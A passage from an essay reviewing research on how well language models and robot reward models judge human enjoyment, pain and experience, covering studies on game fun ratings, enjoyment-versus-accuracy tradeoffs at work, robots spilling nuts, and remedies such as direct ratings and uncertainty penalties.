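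On a second collection, which covered several kinds of judgment, the method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 65% to 86% on everyday morality, but only from 52% to 60% on questions labelled utilitarian, where guessing would get half right. A small Mistral model rose from 67% to 96% on the first and from 49% to 60% on the second. The researchers attribute the weak results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. But their example requires judging how a described experience feels: which of two afternoons of hide-and-seek was more pleasant, one in which a little brother giggled whenever he was caught, or one that tired him out enough to take a nap without whining.

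The low scores therefore fit the idea that text conveys verdicts on wrongdoing better than degrees of enjoyment. They do not show that text lacks information about enjoyment, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 82% on the same kind of question, and people would also disagree about some of the pairs.

Another test of enjoyment used games that hardly anyone could have played or written about. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, described 121 variants of noughts and crosses to people and to language models and asked how fair and how much fun each would be. Models that reasoned before answering generally matched people's judgments better on both questions. On fairness, the most advanced reasoning models agreed with people almost as closely as two halves of the human group agreed with each other. On fun, the results were erratic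 and did not consistently improve with more advanced models.

In a related study, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), most language models predicted people's ratings of fun less well than a program that used features of simulated play, though OpenAI's o1 was a partial exception. Fun ratings are also harder to predict because people vary more in what they find fun. The people in these experiments had not played the games either, so a model that matched their ratings perfectly would have predicted how much fun they expected to have, which could differ from how much they would enjoy playing.

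### Enjoyment against accuracy at work

Even when a model is given accurate enjoyment ratings, it may not weigh them as people do. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked people and 21 language models to act as managers who assign tasks to a human worker or an AI system. For each task, the manager saw how much more or less accurate the human would be than the AI, and how much more or less the human would enjoy the task than their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100.

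The researchers fitted the choices with the same S-shaped formula that reward models use, giving one weight to accuracy and another to enjoyment. Dividing the accuracy weight by the enjoyment weight gives the number of enjoyment points that make up for one point of accuracy, which was 3.46 among 200 people. If the human worker was 10 points less accurate than the AI, a typical person would still assign the worker the task if the worker would enjoy it about 35 points more than their usual work. People gave more weight to sparing a worker an unpleasant task (3.01 enjoyment points per point of accuracy) than to giving them a pleasant one (4.05).

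Most of the models also took enjoyment into account, but 13 of the 21 had exchange rates that differed reliably from people's. Eight gave enjoyment less weight than people did, and five gave it more. Six models gave more weight to providing pleasant tasks than to avoiding unpleasant ones, the reverse of the human pattern.

The biggest difference appeared when projects were described as having low, medium or high stakes. Among another 600 people, the exchange rate rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. The models' rates typically rose by 18.1, compared with 3.2 for people. At low stakes, 17 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave it less. For five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy when the stakes were high.

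This resembles the exercise example, in which a model ranked every pain correctly but gave pain the wrong weight. However, the managers did not have to estimate anyone's enjoyment, because the question stated it, and the researchers say it is unclear how well models would estimate it. They also tested language models' own choices, not a reward model's scores or predictions of human choices. There is no agreed correct exchange rate, so a model that differs from people recruited online is not necessarily wrong, though it would be a poor substitute for them as a judge.

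### Robots that spill the nuts

Reward models for robots score videos, and their errors are easier to see. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three of them on recordings of real robots. Human evaluators had scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the paper measured how often a reward model ranked two attempts at a task in the same order as the evaluators did.

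For picking up and placing objects, the models' preferences matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring or turning objects, and to 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land beside the plate, but two of the reward models' scores kept rising during the spill. In another, a robot told to avoid a bowl lifts a lid and knocks it into the bowl, and all three models gave the attempt high scores. The models seem to have rewarded visible progress without accounting for the mistakes.

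Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mostly of successful attempts because researchers tend to discard failures. They gave one model, which uses GPT-5, examples of failure in three forms. Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding scores for each moment of a failed attempt improved it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

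The written descriptions may have failed because words leave out what makes a movement clumsy, or because GPT-5 had trouble matching a sentence such as "fails to release the object" to the video. Tian and colleagues also consider whether the problem is that reward models cannot feel force or touch, and reply that people judge the same behaviour accurately without those signals. That is reasonable for spilled nuts, but the human evaluators have held cups and lids themselves, and their scores define accuracy in this study. The study also did not directly test judgments of pain or comfort, since nobody was being touched.

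### Asking people who were there

The most obvious remedy is to collect ratings from people during or after the experience. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that experienced utility is measurable, since people can report how they feel from moment to moment. Ratings given during the experience avoid the distortion that occurs when people remember an experience and neglect how long it lasted. But they are a burden on the people giving them, and they miss later effects, such as whether the back pain came back. Collecting ratings both during and after the experience would let developers see where they differ.

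Written comments alone would lose some of this information. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 read what 9,977 baseball fans had written about attending a game and predicted the overall rating each fan had given. Two thirds of the predictions were within one point of the actual rating, but the full set averaged about one point too low. A few real ratings would largely correct this error.

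Developers can't make people try every treatment or suffer every injury, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. Their results are the best evidence here that training on judgments made after the outcome improves a chatbot's behaviour. Simulation works for a missing product feature because a sentence can fully describe it. But when a model simulates how a sore knee will feel, the simulation has the same gaps as the model's training text.

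Reports from other people who have had an experience may be more useful than people expect. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) reports two experiments with undergraduates. In one, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his age, height and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with him. The women who saw only the rating predicted more accurately. The result was the same when 88 students predicted how they would react to another student's evaluation of them. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the improvement at 30 to 60 percent. Participants still believed that information about the event itself would help more.

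Gilbert told Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) that people are better off knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience than knowing anything about the experience itself. A stranger's rating, though only a number on a page, was a better guide than the reader's own imagination. This is a serious reply to the worry that text cannot convey how things feel. Language models have read vast numbers of reviews by people who stayed at a hotel or had an operation, and in that respect a model could predict enjoyment better than a human judge who imagines the outcome. Asking the judge to imagine it may be the weakest part of the usual procedure.

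The reply is limited, however, because the experiments were small and used students from similar backgrounds who had nearly the same experience. A stranger's report helps less when people differ more. Among the tasters of plant-based foods, one person's judgments would correlate with another's at only about .08, and the average judgments of 100 people would correlate with another person's at about .26. A report can also help only if someone has written one, and hardly anyone reviews everyday tasks such as carrying shopping upstairs.

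### Individual feedback, bodily measurements and uncertainty

If people differ, a reward model needs feedback from the person it is meant to serve, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Age, gender and family situation did not help GPT-5.4 predict individual choices between lives, so a short profile is probably a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. Timing also matters. If a chatbot asks Cara to rate its advice before she has taken the tablets, her rating reflects what she expects, which may be wrong. A rating the next day would show that the tablets did nothing for her.

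Bodily measurements could add information that people cannot or will not put into words. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin mention facial expressions and other physical signs of emotion, but note that these agree only imperfectly with one another and with people's reports. In the exosuit experiment, muscle sensors did not predict fatigue once the researchers knew the weight of the box. A sensor in Leventhal's ice water would have given the same reading whether or not people concentrated on the pain.

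Watching someone may work better. In one of the colonoscopy studies, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute. The average of the observer's worst and last estimates correlated at .71 with the patients' later evaluations, compared with .67 for the same average of the patients' own ratings. An observer in the room sees winces and hears groans that a written account would probably leave out, so this result supports collecting observations of people more than it supports relying on readers.

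A reward model could also output an estimate of its uncertainty, and developers could subtract a penalty from uncertain scores. Suppose three reward models score one plan at 1, 3 and 5, and another at 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9. The first plan has a higher average, but the spread in its scores is a good reason to avoid it until someone has tried it. The penalty should help with random errors and unfamiliar cases. It would not help with the model that halves pain if the others halve it too, because their scores would be close together but wrong. In work on robots, Tian and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model trained only on successes provides little basis for estimating how often it mistakes a failure for a success.

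Some uncertainty is about the person rather than the model, and asking them a question can resolve it. For example, a chatbot unsure whether to recommend the stairs can ask how the person's knee is today.
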